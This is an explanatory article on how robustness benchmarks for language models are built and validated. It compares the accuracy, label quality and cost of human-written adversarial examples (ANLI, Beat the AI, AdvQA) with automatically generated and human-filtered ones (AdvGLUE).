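# The cost of robustness evaluation: human-annotated benchmarks and automatically built substitutes

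## What a robustness benchmark measures and what makes it valid

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, each with a recorded correct answer called its label. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Researchers make a robustness benchmark by rewording such questions, adding typing errors, reversing them or inserting something misleading. If a model's answers depend on the subject matter and not just the wording, its score should hardly change.

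A model's score often changes a great deal when questions test the same knowledge in another form. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reworked 1,600 English and Chinese questions about everyday scenes, in which the model picks the most likely of four continuations, into 11,200 such variants. People scored 96% on the originals and 97% on the variants. All 41 models did worse on the variants, and they averaged 9% on those built around a negation, well below the 25% expected from random guessing.

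People wrote or checked most robustness test sets by hand, which is slow and expensive. Language models can now do both, but whether the cheaper set is as trustworthy depends on what one wants to show with it.

### One question, altered three times

Take a question that any adult can answer, with two options: (A) an umbrella, (B) a teaspoon.

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | It is raining hard. What should Anna take to stay dry on the walk to the bus? | A |
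| Typo | It is rainign hard. What shoud Anna take to stay dry on the walk to the bus? | A |
| Paraphrase | It's pouring outside and Anna has to walk to her bus. Which of these would keep the rain off her? | A |
| Negation | It is raining hard. Which of these will not keep Anna dry on the walk to the bus? | B |

The builder can copy the old label for the typo and the paraphrase, but has to change it for the negation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) names these two cases separately. In an invariance test, the model's output should stay the same. For example, misspelling "thanks" as "thakns" in a tweet to an airline should not change whether the model classifies the tweet as friendly. In a directional expectation test, the output should move in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one. For example, adding "You are lame." should not make the model rate the tweet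 as friendlier. The formal definition in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases, because it scores the model's response to the altered question against that question's own answer, which may differ from the original one.

Requiring an altered question to keep the same answer is less strict than requiring it to keep the exact meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts an alteration if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing that a reader needs to reach it. That seems the right test for this purpose. Even a fluent paraphrase would fail it if it dropped the rain from Anna's question.

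Negating a question causes a second problem when there are more than two options, because more than one can become correct. If the options are an umbrella, a teaspoon, a candle and a comb, the question "Which will not keep Anna dry?" has three correct answers. In HellaSwag-Pro, Li and colleagues avoided this by keeping the old correct answer as a wrong one, making the least plausible old option the correct one, and adding two new plausible options. Anna's options would become an umbrella, a raincoat, a hooded jacket and a teaspoon, with the teaspoon correct.

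### The measures

Suppose a model answers 100 original questions and one altered version of each, and gets 90 originals and 70 altered questions right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Robustness drop | 90 − 70 | 20 points |
| Attack success rate, as a difference | 90 − 70 | 20% |
| Attack success rate, as a share of the questions first answered correctly | from 20 of 90 to 30 of 90 | 22% to 33% |

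The attack success rate comes from work on adversarial examples, inputs that someone writes or alters to make a model err where a person would still answer correctly. Researchers define it in more than one way. *TextDecepter* (2020), which presents a method for fooling text classifiers, defines it as the drop in accuracy. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the share of questions the model first got right that it gets wrong after the attack.

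On that second definition the totals of 90 and 70 do not fix the answer. If all 70 lie among the original 90, the model lost 20 of 90, or 22%. But rewording can also rescue a question: *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) records changes in both directions. If all ten questions that the model first got wrong came out right, then only 60 of the 90 survived, and the rate is 33%. To settle the matter one needs the share of questions answered correctly in both versions:

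attack success rate = (original accuracy − share right in both versions) ÷ original accuracy

Li and colleagues publish that share for HellaSwag-Pro, and their English figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o are close to the invented ones: 88.6% original accuracy, 70.2% robust accuracy, and 63.1% right in both. The formula gives 28.9%. Using only the first two figures, and assuming that no question went from wrong to right, would give 20.8%.

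The drop alone is also a poor basis for ranking models, because a bad model can have a small one. Random guessing scores 25% before and after the questions are altered, a drop of zero, which looks much like the human result. In *SAGE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that spans 57 subjects, and tested twelve models on them. Qwen3.5-2B had the smallest drop, from 46.2% to 45.9%, but also the lowest original accuracy. GPT-4o fell the most, from 94.1% to 67.3%, and still had the highest robust accuracy.

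The number of altered versions per question also matters. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) includes a worst-case measure, which counts a question as failed if any of its paraphrases causes a failure. Suppose each paraphrase has an independent 10% chance of causing one. The same model then has a failure rate of 10% with one paraphrase and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, with five.

### Who writes the questions and who checks them

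The oldest method is to have people write the altered questions. They may work from templates, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, or against a live model. In the second approach, called human-and-model-in-the-loop collection, writers look for questions that fool the model, and other people confirm that the recorded answers are right. Writing from scratch gives control over what each question tests, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that it takes a good deal of creativity and effort, and the resulting tests often have low coverage.

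A language model can write the items in a benchmark and leave people to check them, as was done for HellaSwag-Pro. Qwen-Max, a language model from Alibaba, produced 24,260 candidate variants, and human checkers kept 11,200 (46%). The rejects included variants that were not of the requested type, had several correct options, or had contexts that made no sense.

Models can also do both the writing and the checking, as in SAGE, where one small model writes variants and a second, the verifier, accepts or rejects them. Li and colleagues trained both models on the human annotations from HellaSwag-Pro, so human labour is needed only once, at the start, rather than for each new question. The attraction of automation is that it can produce many more variants. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write about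 265,000 paraphrases of some 53,000 questions, far more than a team could write by hand.

In practice the arrangements overlap. For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge samples of 100 altered questions for each pairing of benchmark and alteration, and asked three experts to label 35 per pairing where the alteration seemed most likely to destroy the answer. They report that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. This is reassuring about typos and spacing, but it provides little evidence about negations, which the experiment did not include and which are much harder to get right.

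### Three questions inside "is it valid?"

Psychologists, who have long tested things they cannot observe directly, use the term construct validity for how far a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 445 language-model benchmarks and listed its varieties, including whether the content represents the phenomenon, whether the test resembles real use and predicts performance there, and whether its results agree with those of similar tests. For someone using a robustness benchmark, these reduce to three questions.

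*Item validity* applies to a single example. An example is valid if it has one correct answer, its label is that answer, and it tests what it is meant to test. SAGE treats these conditions as three yes-or-no checks and excludes any variant that fails one.

*Domain validity* concerns use: do results on the set hold for the field in which the model will work?

*Ranking agreement* is the degree to which a benchmark puts models in the same order as a reference set, usually one that people annotated. Statisticians express it as a rank correlation.

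Benchmark builders often skip the last two. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 35% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

A set can do well on one of the three and badly on another. For example, a pharmacy chain might want a model to answer customers' questions about medicines. It has three candidate models, P, Q and R, and two cheap sets of altered everyday questions. Both sets contain the same questions, but Set 1 has correct labels and Set 2 has one wrong label in five. All figures are robust accuracy.

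| Model | Human-annotated reference set | Set 1 | Set 2 | Altered pharmacy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 90% | 73% | 62% |
| Q | 79% | 80% | 65% | 68% |
| R | 71% | 70% | 58% | 75% |

Set 1 has item validity and ranking agreement but would lead the chain to buy the worst model for its purpose, so correct labels do not show that a benchmark predicts performance in actual use. Set 2 has many labeling errors but ranks the models exactly as the reference set does, so a high rank correlation does not show that the labels are correct.

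Even if every item is sound and correctly labelled, a test set made only of typos and one made only of paraphrases may rank models differently. Romanou and colleagues measured the worst drop in score within each group of alterations, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under paraphrasing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. When they padded the prompts with stray characters, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points and GPT-5 lost 0.8.

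### Why a wrong label does particular harm

The figures for Set 2 come from a calculation in which each question has four options, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the three incorrect ones, and a model's errors are spread evenly across those three. If a is the model's true accuracy and w is the share of wrong labels, the recorded accuracy is (1 − w)a + w(1 − a)/3. With a at 90% and w at 20%, that is about 73%.

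If P, Q and R are perfectly robust and also score 90%, 80% and 70% on the original questions, the true drop is zero for each, but the recorded drops are 17, 15 and 12 points. A robustness benchmark compares scores on the original questions with scores on the new ones. The originals usually have older, better-checked labels, so the new label errors lower only the second score, and the whole loss is recorded as fragility. The loss is largest for the best model, because it gives the true answer most often and so disagrees most often with a false label.

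Failing to change the label on a negated question does more harm than a random labeling error because it rewards models that ignore the negation. If the builder forgets to change the label on Anna's question, a model that ignores the "not" and answers "an umbrella" is marked correct, while one that takes it into account and answers "a teaspoon" is marked wrong.

Many builders keep only the examples that fool a model, which raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 altered questions have wrong labels, and a model gives the right answer to 95% of the questions. It will miss about 48 of the 950 correctly labeled questions. It will also be marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 mislabeled ones, because it answers them correctly. If the builders keep only the questions marked wrong, the share of bad labels rises from 5% to about 50%. Human-and-model-in-the-loop collection therefore needs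 a second group of people to check the labels.

The best-known demonstration is *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which examined four automatic attacks on BERT, an early language model from Google. The attacks replace words with supposed equivalents, and one of them, TextFooler, had a success rate of 85% on a news-classification task. Crowd workers saw individual replacements in context and rated whether the meaning survived. TextFooler did best of the four, with 24% of its replacements scoring above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". An attack usually replaces several words, and one bad replacement makes it invalid. With three replacements, the chance that all preserve the meaning is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Based on the number of words the attacks actually replaced, Hauser and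 colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks had not preserved the meaning.

That figure is not exactly the rate of wrong labels, because a changed word can alter what a news story reports without changing its topic, in which case the old label still holds. The estimate also assumes the replacements are independent, though the researchers argue that this, if anything, makes the attacks look better than they are. Even with both reservations, an 85% success rate is much weaker evidence about BERT than it appears to be.

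### What people do with the scores

Researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and policymakers treat the same scores as a signal of what models can do. Buyers and developers use them to choose between models, often on small differences. A buyer picking from a shortlist needs the benchmark to rank the models correctly, while a developer deciding whether a model may answer customers at all needs the score itself to be accurate. Set 2 would serve the buyer tolerably well but badly mislead the developer.

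Studies differ on how well model rankings hold up when test inputs are altered. Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered scores across 34 models but left their ranking relatively stable. Using Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. These results probably conflict less than they seem to. Brittlebench includes typos and padding, which did more damage than paraphrases, and the models Lunardi and colleagues tested range from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so many are too far apart to change places. Models on a shortlist are usually closer in accuracy, so their ranking may be less stable.

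## What it costs when people write the examples

When people write benchmark examples to fool a live model, the builder pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Each successful example therefore costs more as models improve.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives unusually detailed figures on what it costs to have people write examples. Its benchmark, ANLI, tests natural language inference, in which a model reads a short passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

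### From first attempt to confirmed example

The researchers hired writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each example, a writer received a passage and a target label. One passage explained that people use melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, in hand-to-hand combat, and the target label was "definitely incorrect". The writer needed a statement that the passage contradicts but that the model would misjudge, and submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."

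The model labelled the statement immediately, and the writer saw the probability it gave each label. In this example it wrongly chose "definitely correct", so the attempt succeeded, and the writer added a note on why the model might have made the mistake. When the model answered correctly, the writer tried again with the same passage and label, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

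Two other workers, the verifiers, then labelled each statement that had fooled the model. For the melee statement, one agreed with the writer and the other chose "neither", so a third verifier broke the tie in the writer's favour. If the verifiers agreed with each other but not with the writer, their label replaced the writer's and the example could be used only as training data. If no one agreed, the researchers threw the example out.

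At the end of a round, Nie and colleagues set aside confirmed examples for testing, trained a stronger model on the rest of the data and asked writers to fool the new model. The first round used BERT. The later rounds used groups of models based on RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, and drew one at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The third round also added passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to articles.

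| Round | Attempts that fooled the model, before checking | Confirmed by verifiers | Mean tries | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 s |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 s |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 s |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 s |

The confirmed share fell by more than half between the first two rounds. In the third, it rose slightly overall but fell again on Wikipedia passages, so the new kinds of passage were apparently easier to attack.

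Verification removed 38% of the apparent successes in the first round and about half in each later round. Some of the rejected examples were probably just debatable, and others had wrong labels, which accumulate when builders keep only the examples a model gets wrong.

### The cost of one kept example

The cost has two parts, writing and checking:

cost per kept example = (wage × time per attempt) ÷ yield + verification cost per kept example

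Yield here is the share of attempts that ended as confirmed errors. Nie and colleagues do not state a wage, so the wage is assumed to be $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid a similar rate in *Beat the AI*, where workers earned $2.00 for a task that took nine to twelve minutes on average, or $10 to $13 an hour.

In round 1, 199 seconds over 3.4 attempts is 59 seconds per attempt, or about 20 cents. At a yield of 18.3%, each kept example costs about $1.10 to write. If each candidate needs 2.5 judgments on average and each judgment takes 30 seconds, verification costs 25 cents per candidate. Round 1 produced 1.6 candidates for every one that the verifiers confirmed, so verification adds about 40 cents per confirmed example.

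| Round | Time per attempt | Writing | Verification | Total per kept example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 s | $1.10 | $0.40 | $1.50 |
| 2 | 56 s | $2.30 | $0.50 | $2.80 |
| 3 | 44 s | $1.70 | $0.50 | $2.20 |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 46 s | $2.20 | $0.50 | $2.70 |

ANLI's test set contains 1,000 examples from each of the first two rounds and 1,200 from the third. At these rates it would cost about $7,000.

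Multiplying the wage by the published mean time probably underestimates the cost of writing, because the published times seem to leave out much of the failed work. For round 2, it gives only $1.18 per example. At a yield of 8.1%, a confirmed example takes about twelve attempts, but the published mean is 6.4 tries. That is close to the number of attempts per apparent success, before verifiers rejected half of those successes. The medians are lower still (189 seconds in round 2) because a few difficult passages take a lot of time, and a budget has to cover those too.

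*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced an open-source web platform for this kind of collection and discussed whether such collection is too expensive. It reports that each ANLI example cost about $1.00 to create and validate, a figure provided by ANLI's creators. SNLI and MultiNLI, two earlier inference sets that people wrote without a live model, cost about $0.50 and $0.64 per validated example. If the $1.00 covered all the writing and checking time assumed above, pay would be about $5.40 an hour, so either the pay was low or the average includes examples that did not fool the model. For a new set, putting the planned wage into the formula would give a more reliable estimate than the $1.00 figure.

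### What happens as the model improves

The writing cost per kept example is the pay per attempt divided by the yield, the share of attempts that are kept, so it rises steeply once models become hard to fool. At 20 cents per attempt, writing costs $1 per kept example at a yield of 20%, $2 at 10%, $10 at 2% and $20 at 1%.

*Beat the AI* gives a fairly clean comparison because Bartolo and colleagues ran the same task against three models of increasing strength. Workers read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. They fooled BiDAF, the weakest model, 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%.

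The questions also became harder for people. The researchers asked three more workers to answer each question in the validation and test sets, and discarded it if none of them gave a matching answer. The share they kept fell from 88% for questions written against BiDAF to 83% for those written against RoBERTa. Multiplying the two shares gives a yield of about 52% against the weakest model and 36% against the strongest. The researchers acknowledge that some of the discarded questions were probably valid, but the builder still paid for them.

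The problem was much worse a year later in *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), which used ELECTRA, a model that earlier adversarial data had already made more robust. Only 1.86% of the questions were valid and fooled the model, and writing took 81 minutes (4,863 seconds) per such question. At $12 an hour, that costs about $16, not including pay for checking. Workers received a bonus for fooling the model but could also submit questions that did not, so the percentage is not directly comparable with those from *Beat the AI*. An earlier study with RoBERTa found 8.8%, and *Models in the Loop* attributes the drop partly to ELECTRA's strength and partly to stricter validation.

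The same study tested a cheaper arrangement, in which a second model suggested questions and answers that workers could accept, edit or ignore. In the best version, this model was trained on existing adversarial questions, and its suggestions started with the questions that ELECTRA got most wrong. Time per validated success fell to 668 seconds, or about $2.20 at the assumed wage. This saving depends on someone having already paid for the earlier adversarial questions.

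Yield also varies a great deal between tasks. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), workers asked questions about photographs, and 38% of their attempts produced confirmed model errors, compared with 9.5% for ANLI as a whole. Workers soon noticed that the models of the day were bad at counting and at reading text in pictures. A short trial against the actual model is therefore a better basis for a budget than the yield from another task.

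### Costs that come before the first example

The formula leaves out the fixed costs, which are the same whether the set has 100 examples or 10,000. Someone has to write guidelines, build an interface, host the live model so that it answers without delay, and find and train the workers. If these costs come to $5,000 and each example adds $2.80, the average cost per example is $12.80 for a set of 500 and $3.80 for a set of 5,000. A small set for a specialised field therefore looks much more expensive per example than the published averages suggest.

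In *Beat the AI*, candidates practised writing questions and highlighting answers, then completed a full task against BiDAF, and the researchers read every candidate's output before admitting anyone. They kept checking samples of each worker's tasks, and if fewer than 80% were acceptable, they dismissed the worker and discarded all of that person's work. They checked 6 of a worker's first 10 tasks, but only 11 of the first 100 and 16 of the first 1,000, so a few productive workers needed less checking than many occasional ones for the same number of tasks.

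Training, writing and validation together cost about $27,000 for 36,000 questions, or 75 cents each. If every worker wrote the full five questions per $2.00 task, the writers were paid $14,400 for these questions, and nearly half of the total went on training, checking and discarded work. A test set would cost more than 75 cents per question, because 30,000 of the questions were training data that did not go through the answerability check.

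For hate speech detection, one of the first four tasks on Dynabench, the organisers hired analysts instead of crowd workers. They gave the analysts training and feedback throughout, because judging online hate takes more context than a short set of instructions can provide. Annotation in fields such as medicine and law is probably more like this than like ANLI.

### Specialists and teams

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) described their own experience of writing adversarial questions. All three have postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They wrote 100 questions on Dynabench to try to fool a leading reading-comprehension model, sometimes working alone and sometimes in groups on a call. To calculate the annotator time per successful question, they multiplied the length of each session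 by the number of people in it, added up the results, and divided by the number of questions that fooled the model.

| People in session | Questions written | Fooled the model | Person-time per success | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 21 | 1,537 s | $21 |
| 2 | 37 | 19 | 2,778 s | $39 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 4,424 s | $61 |

The $50 wage is assumed because people with postgraduate degrees rarely work for $12. Dividing the person-time by the number of people gives an elapsed time of 26 minutes for one person, 23 for two and 25 for three. Adding people hardly made the work faster, so the cost rose almost in proportion to their number. The annotators suspect that debating each question used up the time, and their confidence ratings agreed only weakly to moderately.

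This is a small study, and its three subjects were also its authors. The groups changed between sessions, and the person working alone may simply have had more practice, since the share of successful questions in solo sessions rose from zero in the first to 61% in the fourth. The annotators thought pairs were useful because the work was less tedious. They suggest writing questions alone, then ranking and improving them together.

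Part of the cost came from Dynabench's scoring rule, which counted the model as correct if its answer shared enough words with the annotator's. For example, Dynabench marked the model correct when it named the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* but the right answer was a sequel. It wrongly marked the model correct in this way on ten of the 100 questions. Five of those came from solo sessions, and counting them as successes would have cut the solo cost per success by about a fifth. The annotators also admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural and unlikely to come up in real use, so even $21 does not necessarily buy a good test question.

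Volunteers can make expert writing look cheap. For *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) recruited experienced trivia writers after finding that crowd workers often produced ambiguous questions. The writers submitted 399 questions through an interface that showed how several question-answering systems responded. An expert editor revised and filtered these, and teams of trivia experts then answered the remaining questions in tournaments and flagged the faulty ones. The final dataset, AdvQA, contains 182 questions, 46% of those submitted.

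The organisers gave out $1,100 in gift cards to the best writers and players, or about $6 per kept question. That is six times the reported cost of an ANLI example, even though it covers only prizes and leaves out the editor's work and most of the participants' hours. People write trivia questions for fun, but a hospital that needs questions about drug interactions cannot count on the same enthusiasm.

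### When the models catch up

An adversarial set also becomes less useful over time, because the next generation of models may solve it easily. Kiela and colleagues argue that such sets may last longer than ordinary ones, which could make the higher price worth paying. They also expect each new round to cost more than the last.

Sung and colleagues devised a measure called AdvScore to tell whether a set is still adversarial. It starts from item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate people's skill and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The probability that someone answers a question correctly is

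P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the person's or model's skill, θ is the difficulty of the question and γ is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker answerers. If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. For an ambiguous question, such as one asking for the capital of Georgia without saying whether it means the country or the US state, γ is close to zero and skill hardly matters.

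The score for one question is then

AdvScore = μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The main term, μ, is the probability that a person more skilled than the average person answers correctly, minus the probability that a model more skilled than the average model does. δ measures how much the most expert people differ in their chances of answering correctly, and lowers the score of questions that may be badly posed. κ raises the score of questions that separate strong from weak answerers. Sung and colleagues define it through an integral that simplifies to κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

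Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0, γ = 2 and δ = 0.05, and that skilled people have a skill of 0.5. If skilled models have a skill of −0.5, a skilled person has a 73% chance of answering correctly, a skilled model has a 27% chance, and the score is 0.82. If the next generation of models reaches 0.5, the score falls to zero. At a skill of 1, the models have an 88% chance and the score falls to −0.27, even though the question hasn't changed.

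Sung and colleagues compared four sets in this way, using ten models:

| Set | μ | κ | δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia) | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (trivia) | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (fact-checking) | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (general knowledge) | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

When the calculation was repeated with only the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024, TrickMe started with the highest score and then fell sharply. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle were negative from 2022 onward, and AdvQA's score declined least.

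AdvQA's lead calls for some caution, because its organisers rewarded the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScore, which gave the set an advantage on this measure. Trivia experts also answered AdvQA alongside crowd workers, while only crowd workers answered Bamboogle. One of them replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. A negative score may therefore mean that the people did not know the facts, rather than that models have become robust. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so AdvQA's positive score may not hold for 2026 models.

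Despite these problems, the approach makes monitoring fairly cheap because people answer the questions only once. After that, the builder just has to run each new model and recalculate.

ANLI has aged too, though less completely. In 2019 the best model that Nie and colleagues tested scored 55% across the three rounds, where guessing gives 33%. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was barely above chance according to Kiela and colleagues. Recent scores are harder to find: *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that results on inference sets have become scarce because attention has moved to general reasoning benchmarks such as MMLU. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) does provide some:

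| Model | ANLI accuracy, average of three rounds |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |

The Grok figure is based on only the first 400 items, and GPT-4o is an old model. ANLI has also been public since 2019, so some of its questions may be in the training data. Even so, these scores leave room for improvement, and ANLI still differs from an ordinary benchmark. When the researchers removed the nouns from the text, GPT-4o kept 26% of its above-chance accuracy on ANLI, compared with 56% on MultiNLI. Apparently ANLI's writers left fewer clues that GPT-4o could use without understanding the sentence. The difference was much smaller for Grok, which kept 38% on ANLI and 43% on MultiNLI.

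To keep the set as hard for new models as it was for the old ones, its builder has to pay for another round of writing, and the cost per example depends on how often writers can fool the new models. If ANLI's writing cost rose to the $16 per example seen with ELECTRA, 1,000 new examples would cost $16,000 to write, compared with about $1,100 in round 1. The new set would also be unfairly harder for whichever model the writers attacked, which matters if the set is used to rank models.

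### Expensive benchmarks with wrong answers

Paying for experts does not guarantee correct labels. FrontierMath, for example, is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems written by mathematicians, although it is not a robustness set. In June 2026 its maintainer, the research organisation Epoch AI, published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

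The other is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks screened by software developers. OpenAI audited 138 of them in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That figure does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. But even if the other 362 tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be defective.

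By comparison, an expert who reviewed 500 ANLI examples from each round found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable, although crowd workers had written them. The three figures come from different kinds of review, so they do not measure the same thing. Still, ANLI had an advantage that higher pay cannot buy, because almost any careful reader can check whether a passage contradicts a statement, but few people can check a research-level proof or foresee every valid way to fix a bug. In a specialised field, finding a second person who can catch the first one's mistakes may be the harder part to budget for.

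## What it costs when people check machine-made examples

A program can alter thousands of sentences overnight without a paid writer. But people have had to read so many unusable results that checking them has used up much of the money saved.

### From automatic attack to kept example

Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) is a robustness version of GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tasks. Wang and colleagues used five of those tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), and three forms of inference (MultiNLI, RTE and QNLI). They ran attack programs on existing examples, using 1,000 for each of the larger tasks. Some of these programs, such as TextFooler, swap words. TextBugger adds typos, and others rearrange the whole sentence.

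An altered question then had to pass four steps:

1. It fools the model under attack, which was BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models.
2. It also fools the other two. This is the transferability filter.
3. It stays close to the original. For word-level attacks, this fidelity filter removes any question with more than 15% of its words changed. For rearranged sentences, it keeps those that a similarity score rates closest to the original.
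4. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label it. At least four must agree, and their answer must be the original label.

To qualify, the workers first had to label at least 85% of 20 unaltered questions correctly, with feedback after each one. Of the 100 candidates for each task, 70 qualified for film reviews but only 33 for MultiNLI.

About 3,200 of the 4,978 test examples came through this process. The rest either add irrelevant text, such as a random web address, or come from human-written sets, including ANLI. Wang and colleagues did not filter these again because they considered them already valid.

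The vote guards against wrong labels but not against bad wording. In one example that passed, an attack changed "influenced" to "infected", producing a question about which strangers have most infected the reader's life. The workers still accepted it as equivalent to a question about who had influenced the reader most.

The finished AdvGLUE set was hard for the models available in 2021. Six standard models averaged between 86% and 93% on GLUE but between 34% and 61% on AdvGLUE.

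### The price of a kept example

Workers earned $1.00 for a practice batch of 20 MultiNLI questions. The main filtering phase paid "twice as much", but its batches held only 10 examples. Workers therefore earned either 20 cents per judgement, if the pay doubled per batch, or 10 cents, if it doubled per question. At 30 seconds per judgement, the lower rate equals $12 an hour, which matches the time and wage assumed in the ANLI estimate.

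Of every 10,000 TextFooler attacks on MultiNLI that fooled their target model, 1,091 reached the workers, who kept 245. They therefore read about 4.5 examples, and made 22 judgements, for each one they kept.

| Attack on MultiNLI | Reached people | Kept | Judgements per kept example | Cost at 10 cents | Cost at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.91% | 2.45% | 22.3 | $2.23 | $4.45 |
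| TextBugger | 19.71% | 12.88% | 7.7 | $0.77 | $1.53 |
| Average of five word-level attacks | 19.25% | 5.64% | 17.1 | $1.71 | $3.41 |

Even at the lower rate, the average example costs about as much as an ANLI example, which cost between $1.50 and $2.80 to write and check. Generating TextFooler's candidates cost nothing in wages, but the workers rejected more than three-quarters of the ones they saw. TextBugger's examples are much cheaper because readers can usually understand the text despite a typo.

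Film reviews also cost less to check, at 43 or 86 cents per kept example, because the pay was lower and workers rejected fewer examples. If rearranged sentences cost as much to check as word-level attacks, the 3,200 filtered examples in the test set cost roughly $3,800 or $7,600 in wages. The practice batches would add about $390.

A builder could reduce this cost by collecting votes one at a time. If an example needs four votes out of five for its original label, voting can stop once two workers disagree with that label or four support it. For TextFooler on MultiNLI, this would cut the 22 judgements per kept example to as few as 11, although collection would take longer.

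A low yield also uses up source questions. TextFooler fooled the target model on 61.5% of the MultiNLI questions that the model had first answered correctly, but only 1.55% led to a kept example. A builder who attacked each question once would need about 65,000 questions to get 1,000 kept examples. That is possible with a large public dataset but probably not with a hospital's own collection.

### Are 90% of automatic attacks invalid?

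AdvGLUE states in its abstract that around 90% of the examples from most attack algorithms either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. This claim is often repeated, but the published filter rates do not show it, because most of the discarded examples never reached an annotator.

The table gives averages for the five word-level attacks. All columns except the last are shares of the attacks that fooled their target model.

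| Task | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | Reached people | Kept | Share of those seen that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 22.5% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MultiNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 19.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 22.6% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 17.9% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 15.3% | 4.9% | 68% |

An attack that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a valid example. Removing it makes sense if the benchmark is meant to be hard for many models, but its failure to transfer isn't evidence that its label is wrong. The limit on changed words is also only a rough guide to validity, since a sentence can keep its meaning after a fifth of its words change.

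The filters and the workers together removed about 90% to 95% of successful word-level attacks, which helps in deciding how many attacks to run. The workers rejected 53% to 71% of the examples they saw, and this rate is the better guide to the quality of the candidates and the risk of skipping the human check.

Even the second figure overstates the share of wrong labels. In 18% to 31% of the examples shown to workers, depending on the task, at least four of the five workers agreed on an answer other than the recorded one, so those labels were almost certainly wrong. In another 32% to 52%, no answer received four votes. Some of these questions had become ambiguous, but others may just have been difficult. Wang and colleagues also tested the qualified workers on 100 unaltered questions per task. The majority vote differed from the recorded label on 15% of the MultiNLI questions and 5% of the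 film reviews, so at least that many unaltered questions would have failed the same check.

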